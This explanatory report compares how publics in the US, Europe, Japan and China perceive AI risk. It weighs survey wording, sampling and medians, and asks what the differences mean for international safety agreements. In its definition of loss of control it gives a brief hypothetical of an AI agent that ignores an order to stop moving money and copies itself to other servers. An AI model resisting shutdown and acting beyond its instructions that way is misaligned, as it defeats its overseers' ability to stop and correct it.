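# How perceptions of AI risk differ between China, Japan, Europe and the United States, and what that means for international agreements

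## What is being compared, and why it might matter for agreements

Researchers have surveyed people about artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2010s, and such surveys multiplied after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Many compare countries. Americans tend to report more worry than hope. In the surveys that include China, people there mostly report confidence. Where Japan and individual European countries fall depends on the question. These comparisons matter for policy because governments are discussing international rules for the most powerful AI systems, and a state whose people see little to fear would seem to have little reason to sign an agreement.

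Events in 2026 fit that inference badly. In June, 52% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, that the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. Three months later the American and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports from a commerce ministry briefing in Beijing. Within days they had also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). (The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports. The US administration now uses that name for all AI, whereas elsewhere it means AI far beyond human ability.)

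So a government whose public worries about AI and one whose public is confident about it found something to agree on, at least on paper. The two publics may differ less than the polls suggest, or they may differ about jobs but not about the dangers that diplomats discuss. Perhaps neither government bases its position on public opinion, or perhaps states can agree without sharing a fear. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing exactly what the polls measure and who was surveyed.

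### Five terms

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, which can differ from the actual risk. For example, a traveller who is calm on the drive to the airport but afraid during take-off perceives flying as riskier than driving, although accident statistics show that driving is more dangerous.

The definition has two parts, likelihood and severity, and a question about "worry" doesn't separate them. Suppose one respondent is almost certain that she will lose her job to AI, but expects to find another within months. Her neighbour puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in fifty, but thinks it would kill everyone he knows. Both might answer "somewhat worried", so a government would learn little from that answer about whether its people would accept limits on powerful AI.

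Polls also measure several things besides perception. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, distinguishes five terms that researchers often use interchangeably. It defines a perception as an interpretation of what AI does to society, an attitude as an evaluation of it, and an opinion as a stated judgement, typically shaped by media and politics. Acceptance is willingness to use AI. Trust, the term that dominates the literature, often determines whether people accept AI where the stakes are high. People can combine these in almost any way. For example, someone may use a chatbot every day and still expect AI to turn out badly.

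Pew's question offers three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It measures an attitude, the balance between these two feelings. Someone who expects both enormous benefits and serious dangers can honestly answer "more excited", and a country full of such people would look unworried in the results.

General concern is worry about AI as a whole, usually driven by jobs, privacy and misinformation. For example, a father might dislike how AI is affecting his daughter's homework, the videos in his news feed and his own trade, without being able to name one worst scenario. Jobs are a large part of this concern in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that majorities in every adult age group expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

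General concern about AI can also include more serious fears. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) lists job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors among the most common worries. A single figure for concern combines these worries without showing how much each contributes.

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human power. For example, a group could use an AI system to design a virus and kill tens of millions of people with it. The AI in this example does exactly what its users want.

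Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. For example, a company might order an AI agent to stop moving money between its accounts, but the agent has copied itself to servers elsewhere and carries on. If the banks recover the money within a week, the company has suffered a loss of control but not a catastrophe. A loss of control is also a catastrophe when the system does damage on the largest scale. The two risks also call for different rules. States would want limits on who can use which capabilities to guard against someone who uses AI to design a virus, whereas they would want testing before release and a reliable way to shut systems down to guard against a runaway agent.

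There has been little academic research on either. Biały and colleagues searched the literature up to early 2025 and found artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) "almost absent" from the empirical studies. The largest group of studies asked about AI in general, and most of the rest asked about particular fields or uses, such as healthcare, security and self-driving cars. Much of the older evidence on how nations "see AI risk" is therefore about general concern or single applications.

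A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about what developers and states must or must not do with AI. One example would be the expectation that a government will promptly warn others when an AI system in its country causes a dangerous incident. The American and Chinese plan for an incident channel is so far a small step towards that norm. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

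### How a cross-national survey works

Pew's survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 is a good example, and *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes in detail how it was done. Pollsters question a sample, a few thousand people or fewer who stand in for all adults in a country. Outside the United States, Pew's contractors interviewed 28,333 adults. In the United States, Pew used a standing panel recruited through random samples of home addresses. In June 2025, 88% of the panel members Pew approached took part. But most households had ignored the original invitation and many recruits had since dropped out, and the response rate including those losses is 3%.

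Pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the respondents, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and scales the others down. Pew weights its US sample by education, race, party and other traits, including how often people use the internet, which is sensible for a survey about technology. Pollsters can't weight by a trait that no census or benchmark survey has measured, so a weighted sample may still be skewed. The published margin of error (1.6 percentage points for the June 2025 wave) covers only the chance variation in who was sampled, not any remaining skew.

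Pew also used different interview methods in different countries. It interviewed people by telephone in Japan and all ten European countries, and at home in India, Indonesia and eight other countries. Nearly all the Americans filled in the questionnaire online. Comparing Japan with the United States therefore means comparing spoken answers with typed ones, and people may answer differently when they are speaking to a stranger. Pew also changes its wording slightly for the telephone.

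Translation also makes comparison difficult. "Excited" and "concerned" need equally strong counterparts in each language, and a translation can have the right dictionary meaning but be stronger or weaker than the original. Sometimes pollsters also have to change the scale. To measure political views, Pew used a scale from extreme left to extreme right in most countries, but one from extremely progressive to extremely conservative in Japan and South Korea.

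International reports usually summarize the national results with a median, which is the middle percentage when countries are ranked from highest to lowest. Pew's concern question covered 25 countries, so the "global" median was the result for the thirteenth, the Netherlands. A median describes a typical country rather than a typical person, because India counts the same as Greece. It can also change when the list of countries changes, even if no one has changed their mind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the countries in the annual AI survey by Ipsos, another large polling firm, have varied over the years.

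The choice of question can matter just as much. In September 2026 two organisations published surveys five days apart, each covering 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) stressed pessimism about jobs and inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published by the polling firm Gallup, reported that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries. Both can be right, because people may welcome a technology on the whole and still expect it to destroy jobs. A reader who saw only one of the headlines would learn about only one of these attitudes.

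The evidence is thinnest for China. Neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the Public First poll covered it. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% dealt with the United States, 8% with China and 6% with Japan, and only about one in ten compared several countries. Anyone comparing a Chinese figure with an American one should check whether the same pollster asked the same question in both countries.

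### Whose perception, and which Europe

Researchers use different methods to study how the public, experts and officials view AI risk. They survey the public. They also send questionnaires to experts, meaning people who build or study AI, and can ask them for probabilities and expect considered answers. But experts are few, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Officials rarely answer questionnaires, so outsiders mostly have to infer their views from speeches, laws and negotiating positions, which serve purposes besides reporting what the speaker believes.

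People can support AI talks between Washington and Beijing for reasons that don't depend on how dangerous they think AI is. After the two presidents met in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that both countries, as leading AI powers, needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Former US officials valued the talks for the insight they offered into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

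Comparing the public in one country with officials in another can suggest national differences that do not exist. If an analyst compares a poll showing that Americans are anxious about AI with an optimistic speech by a Chinese minister, the contrast may come entirely from the difference between citizens and ministers. Analysts therefore need to compare publics with publics and officials with officials.

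"Europe" needs similar care. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the United States that year, compared with 29% of Germans, a share close to Japan's. An average of Italy and Germany would describe neither country. Europeans also differ on who should regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in the European Union (EU) to do so was highest in Germany and the Netherlands, and lowest in France, Greece, Italy and Poland. "Europe" can also refer to different parties to an agreement: the EU, which has its own AI law; its member states, which keep responsibility for their national security; and countries outside the union, such as the United Kingdom. Writers should therefore name the countries when comparing European fears of AI with those elsewhere, and the signatory when discussing what "Europe" would sign.

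### From opinion to agreement

The argument that differing attitudes stand in the way of international rules rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Publics in China, Japan, Europe and the United States differ in how they perceive the risks of AI.
2. Culture explains the difference.
3. Governments reflect what their publics think.
4. Agreements on safety norms therefore become harder to reach.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. The publics may give different answers because of translation or survey mode. They may also differ in general concern about AI but agree about the risk of catastrophe. If the difference is real, income, trust in institutions or recent experience may explain it better than culture does.

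The claim about culture is the one the conclusion doesn't need, since a gap in perception would trouble negotiators whatever its cause. But the cause matters for how long the gap would last. Deep-seated cultural habits change over generations, while a gap caused by job prospects or the news could close within a few years, perhaps faster than states can negotiate a treaty.

The link between public opinion and government policy differs by country. American, European and Japanese voters can remove their politicians from office. Chinese leaders face no competitive national election, and the state has great influence over what people read about AI. If Chinese public opinion matches official policy, the government may have shaped that opinion, so the match would not show that the public influences policy.

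Public perceptions of AI risk may affect whether governments can reach agreements. Limits on AI cost money and may reduce a country's military advantage, and a government can more easily accept these losses when its people see the danger the limits are meant to avert. But states often sign the same text for different reasons, one for safety and another for information about a rival, so an agreement does not always require a shared view of the risk. Nor does shared alarm guarantee agreement. Two governments that both think advanced AI is extremely dangerous may each conclude that the worst outcome is for the other to have it first.

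Someone advising on an agreement can roughly estimate how likely the whole chain of claims is to hold. If each of the four claims has a 75% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 32%. Without the claim about culture, it rises to about 42%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that an argument can sound plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

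## What the comparative surveys find in the United States, Europe, Japan and China

The first claim in that chain, that public opinion differs among the four places, rests on about half a dozen polls, which rank countries in different orders. Italy, for example, tied as the most worried country in one survey and was level with China in another.

### The questions behind the figures

Pew's interviewers outside the United States asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" (Pew Research Center, 2025) and offered the three answers described above. They worked from 8 January to 26 April 2025, and Pew put the question to its American panel from 9 to 15 June. Poushter and colleagues report more concern than excitement in all of the 25 countries except Israel and South Korea.

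In 2026 Pew repeated the question in 37 countries, more than before, and also asked how AI would affect jobs and the gap between rich and poor. Lippert and colleagues published the results on 17 September. The interviews outside the United States probably took place between 8 February and 13 May, the dates that Pew's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) gives for that year's international survey. Australians were the most concerned (53%), followed by Americans and Brazilians (52% each) and Canadians (50%), according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН. The American figure was up from 50% a year earlier, but the two US surveys had margins of error of 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the rise could be chance.

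GlobeScan, an opinion research consultancy, asked people to rate the seriousness of several possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from "very serious" to "not at all serious". It surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025, counting mainland China and Hong Kong separately. But GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, released in May 2026, covers only Generation Z (people born from about the late 1990s on) and ranks countries only by the share who answered "very serious".

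The national samples of Generation Z are small. An average market had about 970 respondents of all ages. If a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error would be about four points for a figure of 13% and about six points for a figure of 40%. The 27-point gap between the United States and China is far too large to be chance, but the order of China, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands at the bottom of the ranking means very little.

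Two further surveys from 2026 are useful mainly for their overall pattern. Gallup found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Public First's June poll of 15 countries, which included Japan but not China, Americans and Canadians took the most negative view of AI's effect on society. GZERO Media describes a growing gap between advanced economies, where people worry about AI replacing office and entry-level workers, and other countries.

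The most quoted figures for China come from an annual Ipsos poll, which Stanford's AI Index reprints. Ipsos asks whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In the 2024 poll, reported in the 2025 Index, 83% of respondents in China agreed, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. These answers are about consumer products, and respondents may judge future systems differently.

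For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, about their trust in AI. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced economies. China was among the more trusting countries and Japan among the least trusting.

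The table gives the national percentages. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Survey and answer | United States | Europe | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025: more concerned than excited | 50 | Italy 50, Greece 47, Spain 39, UK 39, Poland 37, France 35, Netherlands 34, Hungary 33, Sweden 31, Germany 29 | 28 | – |
| Same survey: equally concerned and excited | 38 | Germany 53, France 49, Netherlands 48, Hungary 47, UK 46, Sweden 45, Poland 42, Greece 39, Spain 38, Italy 37 | 55 | – |
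| Same survey: more excited than concerned | 10 | Sweden 22, Spain 19, Hungary 18, Germany 17, Netherlands 16, France 15, Poland 15, UK 13, Italy 12, Greece 10 | 16 | – |
| Pew 2026, from АПН: more concerned than excited | 52 | – | – | – |
| Pew 2026, from АПН: AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71 | Greece 68, UK 61, France 60 | – | – |
| Pew 2026, from АПН: AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 46 | Greece 42 | – | – |
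| GlobeScan, 2025, Generation Z only: dangers of AI "very serious" | 40 | Poland 31, UK 30, Germany 24, Portugal 20, Spain 20, France 18, Sweden 18, Netherlands 16, Italy 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Ipsos, 2024: more benefits than drawbacks | 39 | Netherlands 36 | – | 83 |

The table has almost no figures for China. It has none on jobs, inequality or the balance between concern and excitement, so nobody can place China on the scale that American and European commentators quote most.

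### The effect of a middle answer

The reports that Pew and Gallup published in September 2026 seem to contradict each other. In Pew's survey, concern exceeded excitement in most countries, and АПН lists only five where it did not: Bangladesh, Ghana, Israel, Nigeria and South Korea. In Gallup's survey, negative feelings outnumbered positive ones in at most three countries. Part of the difference may arise because the two firms did not survey the same 37 countries, but the middle answer in Pew's survey probably explains more of it.

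In the 2025 round a median of 42% of adults said they were equally concerned and excited, more than the 34% who were mainly concerned or the 16% who were mainly excited. Had Pew not offered that answer, these people would have had to pick a side or decline to answer. The published percentages show how far they would have had to lean towards excitement to reverse the result. Let *c* be the share who are more concerned, *e* the share who are more excited and *m* the share in the middle, and suppose that a fraction *p* of the middle group would choose excitement and the rest concern. Excitement then wins when

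*e* + *pm* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*m*, that is, when *p* > (*c* − *e* + *m*) / 2*m*.

For Japan the threshold is (28 − 16 + 55) / 110, or 61%. It is about 61% for Germany, 60% for Sweden, 70% for France and 78% for the United Kingdom. If more than about 61% of undecided Germans leaned towards excitement, a pollster who offered no middle answer would report that Germany is optimistic about AI.

In the United States, even if everyone in the middle had chosen excitement, concern would still have led by 50% to 48%. The same is true of Italy and Brazil, but of none of the other 22 countries. Gallup could therefore find optimism nearly everywhere without any of Pew's figures being wrong, and American pessimism should persist under a different question format.

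*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US polls that used random samples. In all five, more Americans took a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the lead depended heavily on which answers people could choose from. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and in each poll only 9% chose the positive one. Quinnipiac University, which telephoned 1,397 adults in March 2026, found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's poll and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

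Quinnipiac asked about good and harm while Pew asked about feelings, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it shows how easily a comparison between countries can go wrong. On Pew's question, concern led excitement by 1.7 to one in Germany and, in 2025, by five to one in the United States. An analyst who took the German figure from Pew and the American one from Quinnipiac would conclude that the two publics feel much the same.

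When a scale includes extreme answers, the same results can support different headlines. When Ipsos polled 2,545 Americans for ABC News and the Washington Post in October 2026, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". One headline could say that few Americans are strongly opposed to AI, and another that strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by more than eight to one.

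### Countries that change places

Pew's and GlobeScan's 2025 surveys have 22 countries in common, and a country's place in one ranking is of practically no use in predicting its place in the other. The rank correlation between Pew's share of mainly concerned adults and GlobeScan's share of "very serious" answers is about 0.02, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If both surveys were measuring one underlying level of national worry, a country near the top of one ranking should be near the top of the other.

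Italy is the most striking case in Europe. Half of Italian adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, yet only 13% of young Italians told GlobeScan that the dangers of AI were very serious. Age may explain some of this gap, since Poushter and colleagues found older adults more concerned than younger ones in 18 of 25 countries. The difference between the questions also matters particularly for Italy, because Pew's question measures concern relative to excitement, and only 12% of Italians were mainly excited. An Italian who finds AI mildly worrying and not at all exciting would count as "more concerned" in Pew's survey but would have no reason to call its dangers very serious.

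Italy's ranking is uncertain even on Pew's own question. It tied with the United States as the most concerned country in 2025 but is missing from the four most concerned countries that АПН lists for 2026.

India moves in the opposite direction. Only 19% of Indian adults were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, the second-lowest share, while 40% of young Indians chose "very serious" in GlobeScan's, level with the Americans at the top. In Pew's survey, just 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, and about a quarter chose none of the three answers on concern. GlobeScan's respondents were young and online. It is quite possible that Indians who know about AI are worried and that most of the others have no view yet, in which case neither figure describes Indian opinion very well.

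How worried South Koreans appear about AI depends on the question, even within the same survey. In 2025, 16% were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share in any country Pew surveyed, and in 2026 they were still more often excited than concerned. Yet 76% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, a share that only Australia matched, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share anywhere. A government that relied on the daily-life question alone would miss these expectations about jobs and inequality.

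In 2025, 61% of South Koreans told Pew they were equally concerned and excited about AI, which is why so few were mainly concerned. Their answer fits a mixture of enthusiasm for AI and fear for jobs.

### Japan

Japan is one of the least worried countries in the world by the usual headline figures. Pew found that 28% of adults there were mainly concerned about AI, and GlobeScan found that 12% of young people there thought its dangers were very serious, tied with Thailand for the lowest share among 33 markets. Lack of awareness can't explain this, because 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in Pew's 25 countries. The figure was 77% among those under 35.

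Japanese adults look less relaxed when the rest of their answers are included. More than half chose "equally concerned and excited". Together with the mainly concerned, they make up 83% of Japanese adults, while the same two groups make up 88% of Americans. That is a gap of five points, compared with 22 when only the mainly concerned are counted. If the middle group is instead added to the mainly excited, 71% of Japanese and 48% of Americans were at least as excited as concerned. On this reading, Japanese and American adults are about equally likely to feel some concern, but Americans are less likely to also feel excited.

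Taking the middle answer literally, as this calculation does, may be a mistake. Someone who feels strongly torn about AI will choose "equally", but so will someone who hardly cares. Pew could tell them apart only by asking about each feeling separately. Japanese respondents may also prefer the middle of a scale whatever the topic, a response style that would need its own tests. Telephone interviewing does not fully explain Japan's share of middle answers, since Pew also phoned Italians and only 37% of them chose "equally".

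GlobeScan's result has a similar weakness. The 12% excludes both young Japanese who consider the dangers of AI "somewhat serious" and those who think they are not serious at all. The ranking therefore shows that few young Japanese chose the strongest answer available, but not how many see no danger.

Japan and China are almost level in GlobeScan's ranking, but they differ widely in trust. Gillespie and colleagues found Chinese respondents among the more willing to trust AI and Japanese respondents among the least willing. Few people in either country may be alarmed, but low alarm goes together with wariness about relying on the technology in Japan and with enthusiasm in China.

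Young Japanese may also be changing their minds. Worry about AI has grown mainly among younger adults in recent years, and according to АПН, Pew found this especially clearly in Japan, Poland, Sweden, Brazil and Australia. GlobeScan conducted its interviews in the summer of 2025, so its figure for young people in Japan, the lowest in the table, may be the most outdated.

### Differences within Europe

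Pew surveyed nine EU members and the United Kingdom in 2025. The share of adults who are mainly concerned about AI ranges over 21 points, from Italy at the top to Germany at the bottom, which is almost as much as the difference between the United States and Japan. France is the median of the nine EU members at 35%, 15 points below the United States and seven above Japan. Europeans are therefore more worried than the Japanese in the median country, but only barely in Germany.

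Concern about AI doesn't follow regional lines within Europe. Among the European countries, it is highest in Italy and Greece, but Spain is level with the United Kingdom. Poland and Hungary are in the middle with France and the Netherlands, so there is no clear division between east and west either. Countries with the same level of concern can also differ in how excited they are. In both Spain and the United Kingdom 39% were mainly concerned, but 19% of Spaniards were mainly excited, against 13% of Britons, so Spanish adults were more likely to take a side.

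Familiarity with AI correlates somewhat better with concern, which tends to be lower where people have heard more. The four European countries where most people had heard or read a lot about AI were France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and all four are in the less concerned half of the ten. Greeks were the second most concerned, and only 34% of them had heard a lot. Pew's worldwide results for 2026 show the opposite pattern, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries, where people have generally heard more about AI. The European pattern is only a hint, because there are just ten countries and Italy doesn't fit well, but it suggests that an explanation for the difference between rich and poor countries may not apply to differences among rich ones.

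Among the young Europeans GlobeScan surveyed, the countries rank quite differently. Poland and the United Kingdom rank highest, followed by Germany, which was the least concerned of the ten European countries in Pew's survey. For the eight European countries in both surveys, the rank correlation is about −0.07. Excluding Italy raises it to 0.4, so Italy accounts for much of the disagreement, but eight countries are too few to establish a weak relationship.

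GlobeScan's survey, which it presented as showing a divide between the United States and China, also shows that young people in much of western Europe are closer to their Chinese contemporaries than to Americans in how many think AI's dangers are very serious. The median for the nine European countries is 20%, half the American figure and only seven points above the Chinese one. Italy is level with China, and the Netherlands and France are within five points of it, which is close to the margin of error for samples of this size.

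European answers about jobs are more alike. In Pew's 2026 survey, 68% of Greeks, 61% of Britons and 60% of the French expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The French share was close to the British one even though only 35% of French adults had been mainly concerned about AI the year before.

### Findings that recur

High American worry about AI is the most consistent finding across these surveys, which used different questions, samples and answer scales. The United States tied for first place in Pew's 2025 survey and for second in 2026. It ranked third on job losses, behind Australia and South Korea, as TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) also notes, and third on inequality. Young Americans tied for first in GlobeScan's ranking, and Americans were one of the two most negative publics in Public First's. Age no longer makes much difference to Americans' views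 on jobs. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, level with the middle-aged.

Americans' worry is also less unusual than a comparison with China suggests. Australians are at least as worried on most of Pew's questions, and Canadians are only slightly less so. The Dutch were slightly less positive than Americans on the Ipsos question, although they rank well below Americans on both Pew's and GlobeScan's measures of concern.

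Publics differ in how exciting they find AI, but the expectation that it will lead to job losses is common across countries. Nigeria was the only one of Pew's 37 countries where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27% to 26%. In all 37, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. In most countries, no more than 10% expected the gap to narrow, and the highest share was 24%, in Pakistan.

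Chinese confidence also recurs across questions about danger, benefits and trust, but in only three surveys, one of which covered only young people. The American result would hold if any one poll were removed. Without Ipsos, the table would have no evidence on how Chinese adults of all ages weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks, only one figure for Generation Z.

No ranking of countries from most to least afraid holds across the surveys, either within Europe or worldwide. Italy and South Korea fit the claim that Europe is more worried than Asia on Pew's question about daily life, but among the young people GlobeScan surveyed, South Koreans were more worried than Italians, by 21% to 13%.

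## How much of the concern is about catastrophe and loss of control

All of these rankings measure general concern, but a negotiator discussing limits on the most powerful AI systems needs to know more specifically how many people think AI could kill on a vast scale or escape human control. Polls on this question rank the countries differently again. Half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, more than in any other European country, but in early 2026 Italians agreed less than eight other publics that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The French agreed most, although only 35% of them had been mainly concerned in the Pew survey.

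### Why general concern is a poor stand-in

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults about AI. Most (72%) said they worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Yet 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

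Worry correlated most strongly with the expectation that AI would do more harm than good, less strongly with belief in extinction, and least with belief in superhuman intelligence. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell more on harms they can prepare for. It also offers another possible explanation, which is that "more harm than good" covers every kind of harm and so would correlate strongly with worry whatever people were afraid of. Either way, we can't infer much from the level of worry about how many people expect a catastrophe.

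Questions about society as a whole have the same problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what people want from AI regulation, asks whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society" on a scale from one to seven. The answers don't separate concern about lost jobs from concern about extinction.

Large majorities of Americans polled in September 2026, after public warnings about rogue AI agents, were concerned that AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were "very concerned". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a somewhat lower figure from the same month. Biały and colleagues cite an older survey in which only 12% of Americans feared catastrophic outcomes from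 advanced AI.

Some of that increase must come from the wording, because "could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with. Asking the same question over time shows the trend more clearly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. So fear of catastrophe has grown in the United States, but mostly among liberals.

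Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. More of the Americans who fear a catastrophe therefore seem to be thinking of human misuse than of a loss of control. In a German survey by the digital industry association Bitkom (2026), which did not make people choose between dangers, 49% feared that AI would gain too much power, nearly as many as the 50% who worried about misinformation that is hard to recognize.

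### The same statements in nine countries

The best evidence on how China compares comes from a survey of attitudes to military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the survey, in which the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents also rated general statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" and that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over more decisions.

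The table gives the average rating in each country. The last column is for a hopeful statement, that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats.

| Country | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | We risk losing control over our lives | AI will cause widespread job losses | AI will help with existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 5.47 | 4.12 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 | 5.36 | 4.24 |
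| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 4.44 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.94 | 4.13 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 5.34 | 4.73 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.29 | 5.03 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.49 | 4.15 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.14 |
| Italy | 4.85 | 5.12 | 5.10 | 4.50 |

Chinese respondents on average agreed that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. They agreed less than Americans did, by 0.70 points, and with samples of this size chance could account for only about 0.15. But they were level with Italians and nearly level with Germans. (The German version says that uncontrolled AI "will" be a threat, which is harder to agree with, so Germans may be more alarmed than their figure suggests.)

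If answers on the seven-point scale roughly follow a bell curve, about 59% of the Chinese respondents and 76% of the Americans gave a rating of 5 or more. Real answers don't fit a bell curve exactly, but the American estimate is close to Quinnipiac's 73%. On the same assumption, a randomly chosen American would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two publics look much further apart on general attitudes. In figures cited by the magazine Asterisk, more than 85% of Chinese people and less than 45% of Americans see AI as more beneficial than harmful.

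The statement about losing control separates China more clearly. The Chinese average is barely above the midpoint of 4, more than a point below the American average and half a point below that of Finland, the next lowest country. By the same rough estimate, 43% of Chinese and 68% of American respondents agreed. However, "losing control over our lives" is vaguer than the loss of control that matters for safety rules. A respondent might be thinking of a bank's software refusing him a loan, even though people could still switch that software off.

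In seven of the nine countries, including China, the existential statement drew more agreement than the statements about jobs, control and the manipulation of voters. This counts against the view that the public cares only about jobs. But the existential statement is the easiest of the four to accept, since agreeing with it only means accepting that AI "could" be a threat if it is "unchecked". Someone who fully trusts their government to keep AI in check can give it a 7 without being worried.

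China was the only country where people agreed more that AI would help humanity against existential threats than that it could become such a threat itself. In France, agreement with the first statement was 1.5 points lower than with the second. Chinese respondents therefore seem to see the danger but expect more help than harm.

General concern about AI was a poor guide to these answers in the six of the nine countries that Pew also surveyed in 2025. Across those six, the rank correlation between Pew's share of mainly concerned adults and agreement with the existential statement is about −0.2. Six countries are too few to show a negative relationship, but the result doesn't support using one question as a substitute for the other.

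Jungherr and colleagues did not include Japan, so there is no Japanese figure to compare with the Chinese and American ones. Japan's low rank for general concern can't substitute for that figure, as the Italian case shows. They also didn't check whether the statements in the table work the same way in every country; they did this only for the items on military AI.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), an earlier comparison of Germany and China, asked people to rate the risk of many possible developments. The Chinese participants rated AI surpassing human intelligence as one of the riskier ones, on a par with AI supervising private life. They put misuse by criminals first, and every one of them gave it the highest possible score. Such unanimity is unlikely unless only a handful of people rated each statement, so the study is weak evidence. But its Chinese participants, like Quinnipiac's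 American respondents, put human misuse ahead of runaway AI.

### Elite students in China

The most detailed Chinese survey about catastrophe is two years older and covers a much narrower group. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited through "Treehole", online platforms open only to current students, and paid 3 to 20 yuan (at most $2.80) per response. About 60% of the respondents were men, which the researchers believe is close to the real proportion.

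They took several questions from American polls, mainly the one by Rethink Priorities. The next table compares the results with American ones, in percent. The 2023 figures are from Rethink Priorities, except the one for a threat to the human race, which is from the YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities wanted to replicate. The last column is from Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 | US adults, 2026 |
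|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 (more harm: 7) | 48 (more harm: 31) | 34 (more harm: 53) |
| Worry little or not at all in daily life | 49 | 72 | – |
| The government should regulate AI | 85 | 70 | – |
| Pause the largest AI systems for six months | 35 for, 43 against | 51 for, 25 against | – |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17 agree, 64 disagree | 46 concerned | 73 concerned |
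| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50 | 67 | – |
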